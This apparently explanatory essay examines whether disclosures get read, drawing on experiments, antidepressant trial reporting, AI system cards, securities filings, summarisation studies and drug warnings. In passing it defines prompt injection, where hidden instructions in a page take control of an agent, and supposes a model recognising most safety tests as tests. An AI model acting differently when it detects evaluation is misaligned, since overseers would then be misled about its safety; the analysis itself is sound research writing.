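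In the main sessions, 294 people each played 30 rounds, switching randomly between the two roles. After every round, both players learned the true number, the report's length and the receiver's guess. Senders used short reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. If receivers had been suspicious enough of complicated reports, unravelling would have led every sender with a number above 1 to report it simply. Senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 chose a report of at least 15 numbers in over 72% of cases, and those with a 9 or 10 chose a short report about as often.

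The tactic misled receivers, who guessed too high by 1.18 on average when the secret number was 1 and by 0.94 when it was 2. Any wrong guess about a 1 must be too high, but receivers who faced long reports also guessed too high when the number was in the middle of the range, which is better evidence that the tactic worked. A sender with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than if receivers had seen through the tactic, while receivers earned 30% to 33% less than they would have with full information. Feedback reduced the receivers' losses on long reports but did not eliminate them, and senders with low numbers learned to complicate their reports more often.

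Receivers had some awareness of the trick. After the last round, the experimenters asked them what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their average answer was 2.5 and the true figure was 3.6, so they were too suspicious of such reports when asked about them in general. During the game, however, their guesses for these reports had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6% of the participants overestimated the average number behind complicated reports, but 33.8% of those who took an arithmetic test overestimated how well they had done on it.

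Jin and colleagues therefore suspect overconfidence as well as naivety. A receiver who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should doubt the sum, because senders with a 7 seldom sent 20 numbers. An overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7. In a statistical model of the game, the measured level of naivety could not explain the high guesses in the middle of the range by itself, but it could when combined with overconfidence. The explanation is tentative, since the beliefs people stated at the end may differ from those they acted on.

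An expert reviewing an AI document has more than a minute, and more at stake than the few dollars in the experiment. But judging whether a set of tests supports a conclusion is much harder than addition, and earlier research found that people tend to be more overconfident about harder tasks. The experiment's result suggests that a company could comply with a rule to report every hazard and still gain much of what it would have gained by staying silent. Of the five conditions, the developer would meet the one that requires writing the hazard down, but the review would fail at a later one because the reviewer would not recognise the hazard.

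Reviewers should not take complicated writing as proof that a developer is hiding something, though. In the experiment, every secret number was equally easy to state, whereas a careful account of how a model behaves under many conditions may have to be long. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) finds that company managers use complexity to obscure in some cases and to inform in others. An AI developer that has tested thoroughly may produce a more difficult document than one that has hardly tested.

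### What the drug regulator saw and doctors did not

Outsiders can rarely measure how much companies leave out, because they would need a complete record to compare with the published one. Such a record exists for drugs in the United States. A company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use to support an application for approval, including the exact methods for collecting and analysing the data. After the trial, it must report the results obtained by those methods and hand over the raw data. Doctors, however, mostly see what is published in medical journals.

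*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The companies had registered 74 relevant trials covering 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. A questionable trial might, for example, have failed on its main measure but succeeded on several secondary ones.

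| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Published reports presented 48 of 51 trials as positive (94%), whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 to be positive (51%). Eleven trials that the FDA had judged unfavourable were published as positive. In all 11, the planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the published literature than in the full set of trials.

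For the doctor, a known result had a 97% chance of being written down if it was favorable and an 8% chance (3 trials out of 36) if it was unfavorable. A single average for P(written | known) would hide this difference, and reviewers of safety documents depend on the rate for unfavorable results.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the unfavourable results went unpublished because companies or researchers never submitted them or because journal editors rejected them. Their study also concerns whether the drugs worked, not whether they were dangerous. It is still good evidence that many individually respectable documents can together give a false picture, and that readers have no way to notice. Even a trial published as negative could mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* reports that, in a later set of 105 antidepressant trials,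 15 unfavourable trials were published as unfavourable, but five of those had a summary concluding that the treatment worked.

Selective reporting can decrease. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 that were not positive, compared with 3 of 36 such trials in the first study. Requirements to register trials publicly and report their results had come into force in the meantime, but with so few drugs it is hard to say how much they contributed. Some selective reporting remained. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, both positive trials appeared in journals and none of the five negative ones did.

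The companies had reported the same unfavourable trials to the FDA. They had to, because the FDA knew about each trial before the results came in and would have noticed a gap. The unravelling argument assumes that readers have this kind of knowledge, but readers of AI documents mostly lack it. Without a list of the tests that an AI developer has started, nobody outside the company can make a table like the one above for its system cards.

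### Gaps in AI documents

Researchers can at least count which subjects AI documents cover, and for years they have found that developers describe how they built a model and what it can do more fully than what can go wrong. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

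More recent counts also cover commercial products. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel or filling in online forms. The AI Agent Index, a project led from Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with their developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing public for 198 of the 1,350 items.

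That is only 15%, but the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with the outside world. For agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety information was missing, compared with 43% for chat agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testing. Only two had documentation of weaknesses to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take control of an agent.

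Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many of the other developers relied on documents about the underlying model. Leon Staufer, who led the work, objects that much of what matters for safety comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory. A customer who reads only about the model therefore misses safety information about the agent built on it.

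Model cards on Hugging Face show a milder version of the same imbalance. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. They write that coverage of safety-critical subjects often fell below 50%, but their more detailed figures are mixed. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and 60% on bias, while only about 20% dealt with interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's internal workings. The larger problem was that many cards mentioned safety without any specifics.

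The same researchers also had AI models score the public documentation of 50 models against a checklist that gives most weight to safety. Leading developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points for deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety, which were also worth 200 points each.

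*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, so the original developer has little control over how they are used. Of the 500, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety-specific content. Rao and colleagues found a far lower share, with a section on risks in 14% of cards, because they counted every model on the site, including hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone uses.

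Chae and colleagues also tested whether popular models had better documentation. They counted words related to safety and governance in each model card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The company that made the model mattered more. Meta and Google used many such words, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. If users penalized developers for leaving information out, one might expect sparsely documented models to be less popular, but there is no sign of that in the data. This is weak evidence, because people choose models for many other reasons, but it fits the laboratory finding that readers do not penalize senders for leaving information out.

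### What a gap can mean

These counts don't measure concealment. A section may be missing because the developer left out a bad finding, never ran the test, or put the information elsewhere. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards they studied, including 97 for usage information, so a search can easily miss existing material. They also describe how engineers, safety staff and communications staff work separately and keep information in different internal systems. A known hazard can therefore fail to reach the public document without anyone deciding to hide it.

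A completed section does not prove that the developer tested the model well either. A keyword search counts a card as covering safety if it warns that the model "may generate harmful content", but Chae and colleagues criticise such warnings for omitting how the developer tested the model and under what conditions it failed. A specific statement may also be inaccurate, as when Anthropic overstated the results of a staff survey in one of its reports. Scoring documents for completeness may even make matters worse if developers respond by adding text that takes little effort to write. Jin and colleagues cite research from other industries in which firms focused on what they had to report and neglected the rest.

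Some developers have good reasons to withhold what they know. A full description of a successful attack on a model's safeguards helps the next attacker, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. The questions in a test of a model's weapons knowledge may be dangerous, and publishing them would let other developers train on them, which would spoil the test. Trade secrets are a weaker reason, because a company can usually describe a hazard without explaining how it built the model. But some findings do reveal the method, for example when a fault comes from a particular source of training data.

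The law causes some gaps. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that can produce sexual images of children. Developers would normally test for this ability by prompting the model, but US law prohibits anyone from deliberately generating such images, with no exemption for developers' tests. Some developers test harmless substitutes, such as whether a model can combine two other concepts that appeared only separately in its training data, and others avoid the subject. Police are allowed to run the real test but often lack the money or expertise. Image models may therefore have lost some of their child safety points on Mamirov and colleagues' checklist because their developers could not legally run the test.

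The reason a developer's documents don't cover a hazard often matters less to a customer than to a regulator or court deciding whether the company did anything wrong. If an agent will handle payments and its developer has published nothing on prompt injection, the developer either did not test for it or did not share the results. In both cases, the customer has no evidence that the agent is safe to use.

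Developers could make it much easier to interpret what they leave out without revealing anything dangerous. They could list every safety test they started, with its date, and mark each result as published, withheld or unavailable, with a reason. For example, a developer could write that it had tested a model's resistance to a certain class of attack, found a weakness and sent the details to a regulator in confidence. If someone could verify that the list was complete, it would give readers of AI documents some of the kind of information the FDA has.

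A duty to publish test results would also give a developer a reason not to run a test whose result it fears. In the example with four levels, a developer that suspects its model is at level 1 or 2 can expect a published result of about 1.5. If it skips the test, customers who treat untested models as average will assume 2.5. A duty to publish results therefore works best together with a duty to run certain tests. Regulators can require tests for known hazards such as prompt injection, but they cannot specify tests for hazards that nobody has thought of.

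## Who reads securities filings, and what their length does

Even if a developer runs every sensible test and publishes every result, somebody still has to read the results. Outsiders cannot count how many people open a system card or how many finish it. Researchers do have such counts for the reports that American companies write for investors, and they can also see what happened to the companies afterwards.

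A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. *Words Matter* (2025) explains that the 10-K contains audited accounts, management's discussion of the results and an explicit account of the company's risks. The quarterly report, the 10-Q, is shorter and its accounts are unaudited. Since May 1996, public companies have had to file nearly everything through the online system EDGAR. *Crawling EDGAR* (García and Norli, 2012) points out that anyone with an internet connection can read a filing within seconds of its arrival.

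This makes the 10-K unusually easy to study. Its standard sections let researchers compare one year's text with the next, and the SEC's servers log each request for a document. The share price also shows, often within minutes, whether investors learned anything from the filing.

### Counting the readers

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined EDGAR's server logs for 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its filing. Reports from companies without publicly traded shares received almost as many requests, so some readers may not have been choosing shares. Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally do not research the businesses whose shares they buy.

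To count human readers, researchers first have to exclude programs that download filings in bulk. A data series from the University of Notre Dame, based on Loughran and McDonald's paper, leaves out programs that identify themselves and any internet address that makes 50 or more downloads in a day. This rule can exclude people who read many filings and include programs that download slowly. *Using the EDGAR log file data set* (2017) compares three such rules and reports that their estimates of a sample 10-K's readership can differ by up to 27%. The logs also have gaps, including more than seven months in 2005 and 2006 that the SEC labelled lost or damaged.

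The logs miss many readers too. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, note that investors can get the same information from a company's own website, Yahoo! Finance or a Bloomberg terminal. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, add that a data vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients. But someone who requests a 10-K may read only a page. The average 10-K between 1995 and 2014 had 44,430 words, which would take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute.

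More recent logs are even harder to interpret. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser rule, counting an address as a machine if it downloads the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. By that rule, machines made 39% of downloads of annual and quarterly reports in 2003, 78% in 2016 and 92% in the first half of 2017. Logs also exist for May 2020 to June 2025, but they contain different information from the older ones (SEC, *EDGAR Log File Data Sets*, 2015, since updated). A new count of human requests would therefore be hard to compare with the figure of 28.4, and it would describe a shrinking share of the traffic.

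The low count alone does not prove that investors overlook what companies disclose. Share prices are better evidence because they show whether investors acted on the disclosures.

### Warnings in the changed text

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. The simplest to explain, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose last year's report contained the sentence "We expect demand to increase". The first two replacements below come from the paper, and the third, added here, shows a weakness of the method.

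| This year's sentence | Words in both / words in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| We expect worldwide demand to increase | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |
| We expect weakness in sales | 2 / 8 | 0.25 |
| We expect demand to decrease | 4 / 6 | 0.67 |

The third sentence reverses the forecast, but its score is fairly high. The measure detects that a company has rewritten its report, but not what the new words mean.

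Even so, changes in the text predicted share prices. Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their text had changed. They then tested a strategy of buying shares in the group that had changed least and selling short the group that had changed most. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. With companies weighted by size, the strategy would have earned 34 to 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month more than standard models of share returns predict, or up to 7% a year.

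The study's best-known figure, 188 basis points a month, is based only on changes to the risk factors section. Cohen and colleagues call their results for individual sections suggestive rather than definitive, because the results varied with the method. The smaller figures are a safer guide to the effect of changes in the whole report.

About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Companies that changed their reports heavily later had lower profits and more bankruptcies, yet on average their share prices did not react when the reports came out. Prices fell over the following months, as the bad news emerged in other ways.

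The medical products company Baxter is an example. Its 10-K for 2009, filed on 23 February 2010, mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the previous year's and used the word "recall" 50% more. It also added the word "substantial" to a warning about possible additional charges related to the pump. The share price did not move. In late April *The New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules for such pumps, and in early May it reported a recall of Baxter's. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

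The reports therefore contained warnings that were useful to anyone who acted on them, but most investors overlooked them. A 10-K often repeats news that the company has already announced. That could explain why prices don't react to it, but old news should not predict further falls. Cohen and colleagues also found that prices reacted at once when more readers had downloaded both the current report and the previous year's, and that the later drift was weaker in those cases. The weaker drift was statistically significant on only two of the four measures, so this is modest support for the idea that comparing the reports made the difference.

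The asset manager Research Affiliates repeated the test with newer data in *Reading Between the Lines* (Nguyen and Shim, 2026), sorting the 1,000 largest US stocks into three groups by how much the companies had changed their reports. From 2015 to September 2025, the companies that had changed their reports most did worse than the whole set by 2.4% a year, and those that had changed them least did better by 1.7%. The firm has a commercial interest in such signals, and Nguyen and Shim acknowledge that large, stable companies may have done well in that decade for other reasons. Their suggestion that investors may demand higher returns for the uncertainty signalled by a rewritten report does not fit well, since the companies with rewritten reports had lower returns.

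### How reports get longer

The average 10-K was about six times as long in 2014 as in 1995, and the number of changes from one year to the next had grown more than twelvefold. One reason is that investors often sue companies for leaving out bad news, so lawyers have more reason to add warnings than to remove them. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies changed their cautionary language more when the risk of a lawsuit was higher, but did not remove the old warnings when the risk fell.

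Passages about AI are now making filings longer. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) finds that such passages in SEC filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while those describing a company's actual use of AI grew only about threefold, so the share describing actual use fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of British annual reports, cites an analysis of more than 30,000 US filings in which mentions of AI risk rose steeply but descriptions of what companies were doing about it stayed generic. Filings now contain more informative passages about AI, but readers must search through far more text to find them.

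This is disclosure overload, though it is hard to prove how much of investors' inattention comes from length. Cohen and colleagues say only that length and complexity are perhaps to blame. They cite a study in which stock prices reflected less of the earnings news in the three days after a quarterly report if the report was long or hard to read. But complicated companies may write longer reports, and their news would take longer to understand in any format. Companies may also make some reports hard to read on purpose, as senders did in the experiments when they hid low numbers in long tables.

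Presentation seems to matter as well as length. About a third of the filings in *Lazy Prices* made explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year". The delayed price falls occurred mainly among companies that made no such comparisons. AI developers could easily do the same by listing, at the front of each system card, which risks, test results and safeguards have changed since the previous model.

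### What careful readers found at Enron

The energy trader Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, is a common example of how a few determined readers can find what others have missed. In September 2000 the journalist Jonathan Weil reported in *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition that much of the profit at energy traders, including Enron, consisted of estimates of what long-term contracts would earn. The investor Jim Chanos read the article, studied Enron's filings and began to sell its shares short that November.

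Enron's filings disclosed this way of calculating profits and, in footnotes, the company's large deals with partnerships run by one of its senior officers. But Chanos later told Congress that his firm had read those footnotes repeatedly and could not work out how the deals affected Enron's finances. In 2002 an investigating committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, concluded that the footnotes had not conveyed the substance of the deals, some of which concealed losses.

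A careful reader could find good reasons to distrust Enron but could not find the fraud itself. Comparing one year's wording with the next would not have helped much either. Nguyen and Shim report that Enron's filings gave little warning by their measure. They think the measure works when a company has to disclose worsening conditions, but not when it is hiding them.

An expert reading a system card may be in a similar position to Chanos. The expert may notice that a developer tested a medical chatbot in only one language, and distrust the claim that its advice is safe, but someone has to run the chatbot to find out which doses it gets wrong.

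### How a few investors can protect the rest

When enough informed investors sell a share, its price falls, so people who have never opened the company's 10-K pay less for it. Chanos therefore did not need to persuade other investors to read footnotes. In a theory the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz developed in the 1970s, trading profits pay for gathering information. Someone who had sold short $10 million of Baxter's shares before the news, for example, could have made about $2 million, which would pay for a lot of research.

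On this view, 28.4 requests for a report may be plenty if some come from skilled investors with money to trade. Some evidence supports this view. Cao and colleagues found that half of the ten biggest machine downloaders were hedge funds known for computerised trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. They also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a filing's expected machine downloads was associated with the first trade in a profitable direction coming about 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

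But the argument cannot explain why prices took months to reflect the warnings documented in *Lazy Prices*, or why Nguyen and Shim still found the pattern long after the study became public. Nguyen and Shim suggest that the signal is too slow for the fastest traders and too subtle for most others. A few informed readers can protect everyone else only when they find the warning and trade on it heavily enough to move the price.

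An AI system has no market price that falls when an expert finds a flaw in it. If a bank's specialist spots a serious weakness while reading a system card and advises against buying the system, the bank avoids the problem, but the next customer sees the same card and the same subscription fee. The developer's share price, if it has one, is a poor substitute because it reflects the whole business, and a flaw in one model may hardly affect it.

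People who find problems in AI systems also have weaker incentives to publicise them. A short seller gains when other investors learn of a company's problems. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may gain little by publishing it, and a criminal who finds it gains by keeping it secret.

Customers who do not read system cards would need some other way to benefit from what experts find. A large customer could refuse to buy until the developer fixed a fault, which would help smaller customers if the developer fixed it for everyone rather than adding a filter for that one customer. Insurers might come closest to doing what a share price does, because they could raise premiums for every business that used a hazardous model, including those that had not read the documents. But an insurer would still have to pay somebody to find the hazard, and it would care mainly about harms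 that lead to claims. Journalists and researchers can warn the public, but a warning helps only people who hear it, whereas a lower share price affects everyone who buys the shares.

### Programs that read for people

Language models can process a long report in seconds, but the best-known study suggesting that they solve the problem of too much text no longer counts as evidence. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries were much shorter than the original company disclosures and explained share-price reactions better. Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025, after a co-author tried and failed to replicate key results.

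Newer experiments show how a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut 300 management discussions from large US companies' quarterly reports to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each text supported a positive, neutral or negative view of the shares. Their judgements of the summary and the original differed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when they read the original twice.

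The summaries tended to keep the main results and drop the details needed to interpret them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in 16% to 19% of cases. Asking the summarising model to preserve qualifications reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

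All the models were small, and models rather than people made the judgements, so the exact figures may not carry over to an analyst using a stronger system. But this kind of loss matters for AI documents, because a summary of a system card might keep a low failure rate and omit that the model had recognised most of the tests as tests.

Reading the full text does not necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, gave models the same information about a company, including a risk disclosure, surrounded by between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text. Even in the longest version, the models could still find the disclosure when asked about it. But as the text grew, the disclosure stopped having a detectable effect on their investment judgements. At the greatest length, it retained only 12% of the influence it had in a short text.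 That figure rose to 67% when the models first answered a question about the risk and then made their judgement with the answer in view.

A search tool that chooses what a model sees can also miss the relevant passage. Du and Tang asked six models 432 questions about figures in company filings. The models answered 47.2% correctly when a keyword search selected the text, and 99.5% when the researchers gave them exactly the right passage. These questions had definite numerical answers, but a reviewer looking for an unfamiliar hazard may not know what to search for.

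Programs can process every page of a document, compare it with last year's version and answer specific questions about it, which largely solves the problem of getting through the text. They are less reliable at judging how much a passage matters, which is part of the recognition step, and they cannot find a hazard that the developer left out.

It may be safer to use a program to choose what a person reads. Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023), in *Uncovering Information*, trained a language model on each company's past disclosures and measured how surprising it found each word in a new one. If the model gives a word probability p, the word carries this much information:

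I = −log₂ p

A word to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit of information, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about ten. Adding up these values shows which paragraphs contain something new, and the analyst can then read those paragraphs in the original, with the caveats intact. Filings that scored higher also produced larger price movements. A reviewer could score a developer's successive system cards in the same way. However, surprising text is not always important, and a hazard described in the same words for years would not stand out.

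### How companies write for programs

Companies know that programs read their filings. For years, many of these programs judged a report's tone by counting negative words. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of such words for financial documents, which became a standard tool for investors and researchers. Cao and colleagues found that after its publication, companies expecting many machine downloads reduced their use of the listed words relative to companies expecting few. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, and they did not diverge in their use of words from an older, general-purpose list. The timing makes it likely that the companies were writing for the programs.

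The same companies also made their filings easier for software to process, which helps readers. Avoiding negative words is less helpful, because the tone of a report can improve while the business stays the same. An AI developer could go further by rewriting a draft system card until a popular language model's summary of it no longer mentioned an awkward finding. Reviewers can make this harder by using several models and asking each to quote the passages behind its conclusions. Lee and colleagues found that different models keep different facts from the same document, so a developer that had tailored a card to one model could not be sure which facts the others would keep.

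## What doctors do with drug labels and warnings

Drug labels have advantages over annual reports as warnings. Doctors have the training to understand them, and a doctor who overlooks a danger may harm a patient. Researchers can also use prescription records to see what doctors did after a warning, instead of only counting how many people read it.

In the United States, a prescription drug's label is a long technical document for health professionals. It covers the drug's uses, doses, side effects, clinical trials and contraindications, which are conditions or other medicines that make the drug unsafe for a patient. The manufacturer drafts the label, but only the FDA has authority over the final content, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The FDA decides after examining the trial data, whereas AI developers generally publish system cards without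 outside approval. If trained readers miss hazards in a text that a regulator has checked, readers of system cards are unlikely to do better.

The FDA's strongest alert is the boxed warning, a short text inside a black border at the top of the label. The FDA introduced it in 1979 for life-threatening reactions and for serious risks that doctors can prevent through careful use. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 626 drugs with one in December 2025.

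### Too many side effects to take in

In December 2009, researchers used software to extract the side effects from 5,602 drug labels. The median label listed 49 different side effects, the mean was 69.8, and one label listed 525. The lists were longer for newer drugs and for the 200 most commonly dispensed drugs.

Critics call this overwarning, and it is a form of disclosure overload. In 2006 the FDA tried to reduce it by adding a summary and a table of contents to the label and discouraging companies from listing every reported event, however rare or minor. Three years later, the researchers saw no sign that this guidance had worked. One likely reason is the fear of lawsuits, which also made annual reports longer. The National Academies quote a Dr Staffa on the worry that leaving out even a theoretical interaction between two drugs could lead to liability later.

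If a reader takes in k items at random from a list of N, the chance of noticing any particular item is k/N, which falls as the list gets longer. A doctor who takes in 10 of 70 side effects this way has a 1 in 7 chance of noticing a given one.

| Side effects on the label | Labels of this kind in 2009 | Chance of noticing a given one, if the reader takes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The median | 20% |
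| 70 | About the mean | 14% |
| 150 | 588 labels had more | 7% |
| 300 | 84 labels had more | 3% |
| 525 | The maximum | 2% |

If three of the 70 side effects are serious, this reader has a 37% chance of noticing at least one of them, but about a 1 in 450 chance of noticing all three.

Real doctors don't read drug labels at random, and the FDA puts any boxed warning at the top so that they don't have to. A doctor who reads only the top will see it whether the list further down has 50 items or 500. This works only if the box stays short. Bindel and Seifert sorted the harms in boxed warnings into 22 categories and found an average of 1.6 categories per drug, so the FDA has kept most boxes fairly narrow.

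An AI developer could also put the most serious hazards at the top of a system card. But the developer would choose them itself and might prefer hazards it had already fixed.

A long list can also give false reassurance. Sullivan, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Physicians' use of and preferences for FDA-approved prescribing information*, interviewed 70 physicians about fictitious labels and found that physicians may mistake a long list of examples of interacting drugs for a complete one. A doctor who makes this mistake may conclude that a combination is safe because the patient's other medicine is not on the list. A customer could misread a long list of known failures in a system card in the same way.

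### How much of a label doctors open

An FDA-funded experiment recorded which parts of a drug label doctors opened. The researchers showed 500 primary care physicians an interactive label for an invented drug that relieved chronic pain and reduced the risk of heart attack. The physicians started at a contents page and could click through to any section. The researchers asked them to look at the label to help the FDA improve it in the first task, and to concentrate on how well the drug worked in the second. The share of physicians who opened nothing beyond the contents page was 20.8% in the first task and 24.6% in the second.

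These figures may not reflect ordinary practice. The researchers suggested that some physicians might prefer other sources of information or might not have followed the instructions. The physicians were volunteers from an online panel, and most of the 3,000 invited did not take part. Many of the reference works and apps that doctors use also draw on the label, so a doctor may know its contents without opening it. On the other hand, the researchers had asked these physicians to look at the label, and nobody asks them to do that during a normal working day.

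Physicians who did read the label mostly looked at the practical sections, such as doses and contraindications. The researchers then asked some of these physicians about using the drug to treat pain. In this group, physicians who had opened certain sections thought the drug was riskier, and those who had spent longer on some sections were less willing to prescribe it. Reading may have changed their minds, or physicians who already had doubts may have looked harder for risks. The researchers found fewer such links among physicians they asked about using the drug to prevent heart attacks.

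### A warning that changed little

The heartburn drug cisapride, sold in the United States from 1993, could cause a life-threatening heart rhythm in some patients. The danger was greater for people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning to list these contraindications, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

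*Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary from the federal health research agency AHRQ, describes a study by Walter Smalley of Vanderbilt University and colleagues. They used records from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, to calculate the share of cisapride users who had a contraindication in the year before the FDA's action and in the year after it.

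| Site | Year before | Year after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% | 8% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% | 3% |

The manufacturer and the FDA knew of this hazard and had described it in the most prominent place available. The first two of the five conditions for detection therefore held, so the relative fall gives a rough idea of how often doctors read the warning, recognised the danger and acted on it. By that measure, the strengthened warning stopped between 3% and 8% of the dangerous use. This estimate may be too low, because cisapride already had a boxed warning and the most attentive doctors may have changed their habits earlier. The percentages also cover only patients still taking the drug, so they might not reflect the reduction in patients at risk if some doctors stopped prescribing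 it altogether.

Some doctors may have read the warning on cisapride and still failed to apply it. Following it required knowing each patient's other illnesses and medicines, including those prescribed by other doctors. Bindel and Seifert cite evidence that prescribers often do not follow boxed warnings, and think the likely reasons include complicated treatments and patients with several illnesses. In 2000 the manufacturer ended general sales of the drug in the United States, which protected patients whether or not their doctors had read the label.

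### Warnings that changed prescribing

Other warnings have worked better. A 2012 review of 49 studies found that some of the FDA's warnings had strong effects, though many had delayed effects or none.

A recent warning about montelukast, an asthma drug, had some effect. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects, including depression and suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) analysed insurance records for roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month from October 2017 to December 2022. It used interrupted time series analysis, estimating the trend before the warning and testing whether the level or slope changed afterwards.

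Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who were not taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, this number fell by 1.7, or almost 30%, and stayed low. Total use fell by only about 5%, from 160 to about 152 per 1,000 patients by the end of 2022. Part of that drop came from having fewer new users, so people already taking the drug probably responded even less. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that some patients and doctors had not heard of the warning, while others saw no side effects and thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Some patients also had few other treatments to try.

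The COVID-19 pandemic probably does not explain the fall in montelukast use. It began in the same month as the warning and disrupted all kinds of medical care, but the use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising after March 2020.

Many studies of warnings lack this kind of check. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that simple before-and-after comparisons can overstate a warning's effect because they ignore existing trends. Studies with stronger designs tend to report smaller or mixed effects. For example, use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in Canada fell substantially between May and October 2007, before the official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether the warning added to this decline.

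### What the effective warnings had in common

Shanmugam and colleagues think a warning's effect probably depends on how severe the harm is, how good the evidence is, whether doctors have alternatives and how well the regulator communicates the warning. Doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolone antibiotics after a warning about nerve damage, but a later warning for the same drugs about tears in the aorta had no measurable effect.

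Clear instructions also seem to help. Regulators in the United Kingdom warned in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence in Scottish data that the 2004 warning had reduced prescribing than that the 2009 warning had. The two warnings differed markedly in design and distribution. The result fits earlier American research, which found that warnings had more effect when they clearly specified what prescribers should do.

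But the cisapride warning was specific too, and it came with a letter about a deadly side effect. A plausible explanation is that it was harder to act on. Doctors could respond to the montelukast warning by choosing something else for the next new patient, while those who kept using cisapride had to check every patient's illnesses and other medicines.

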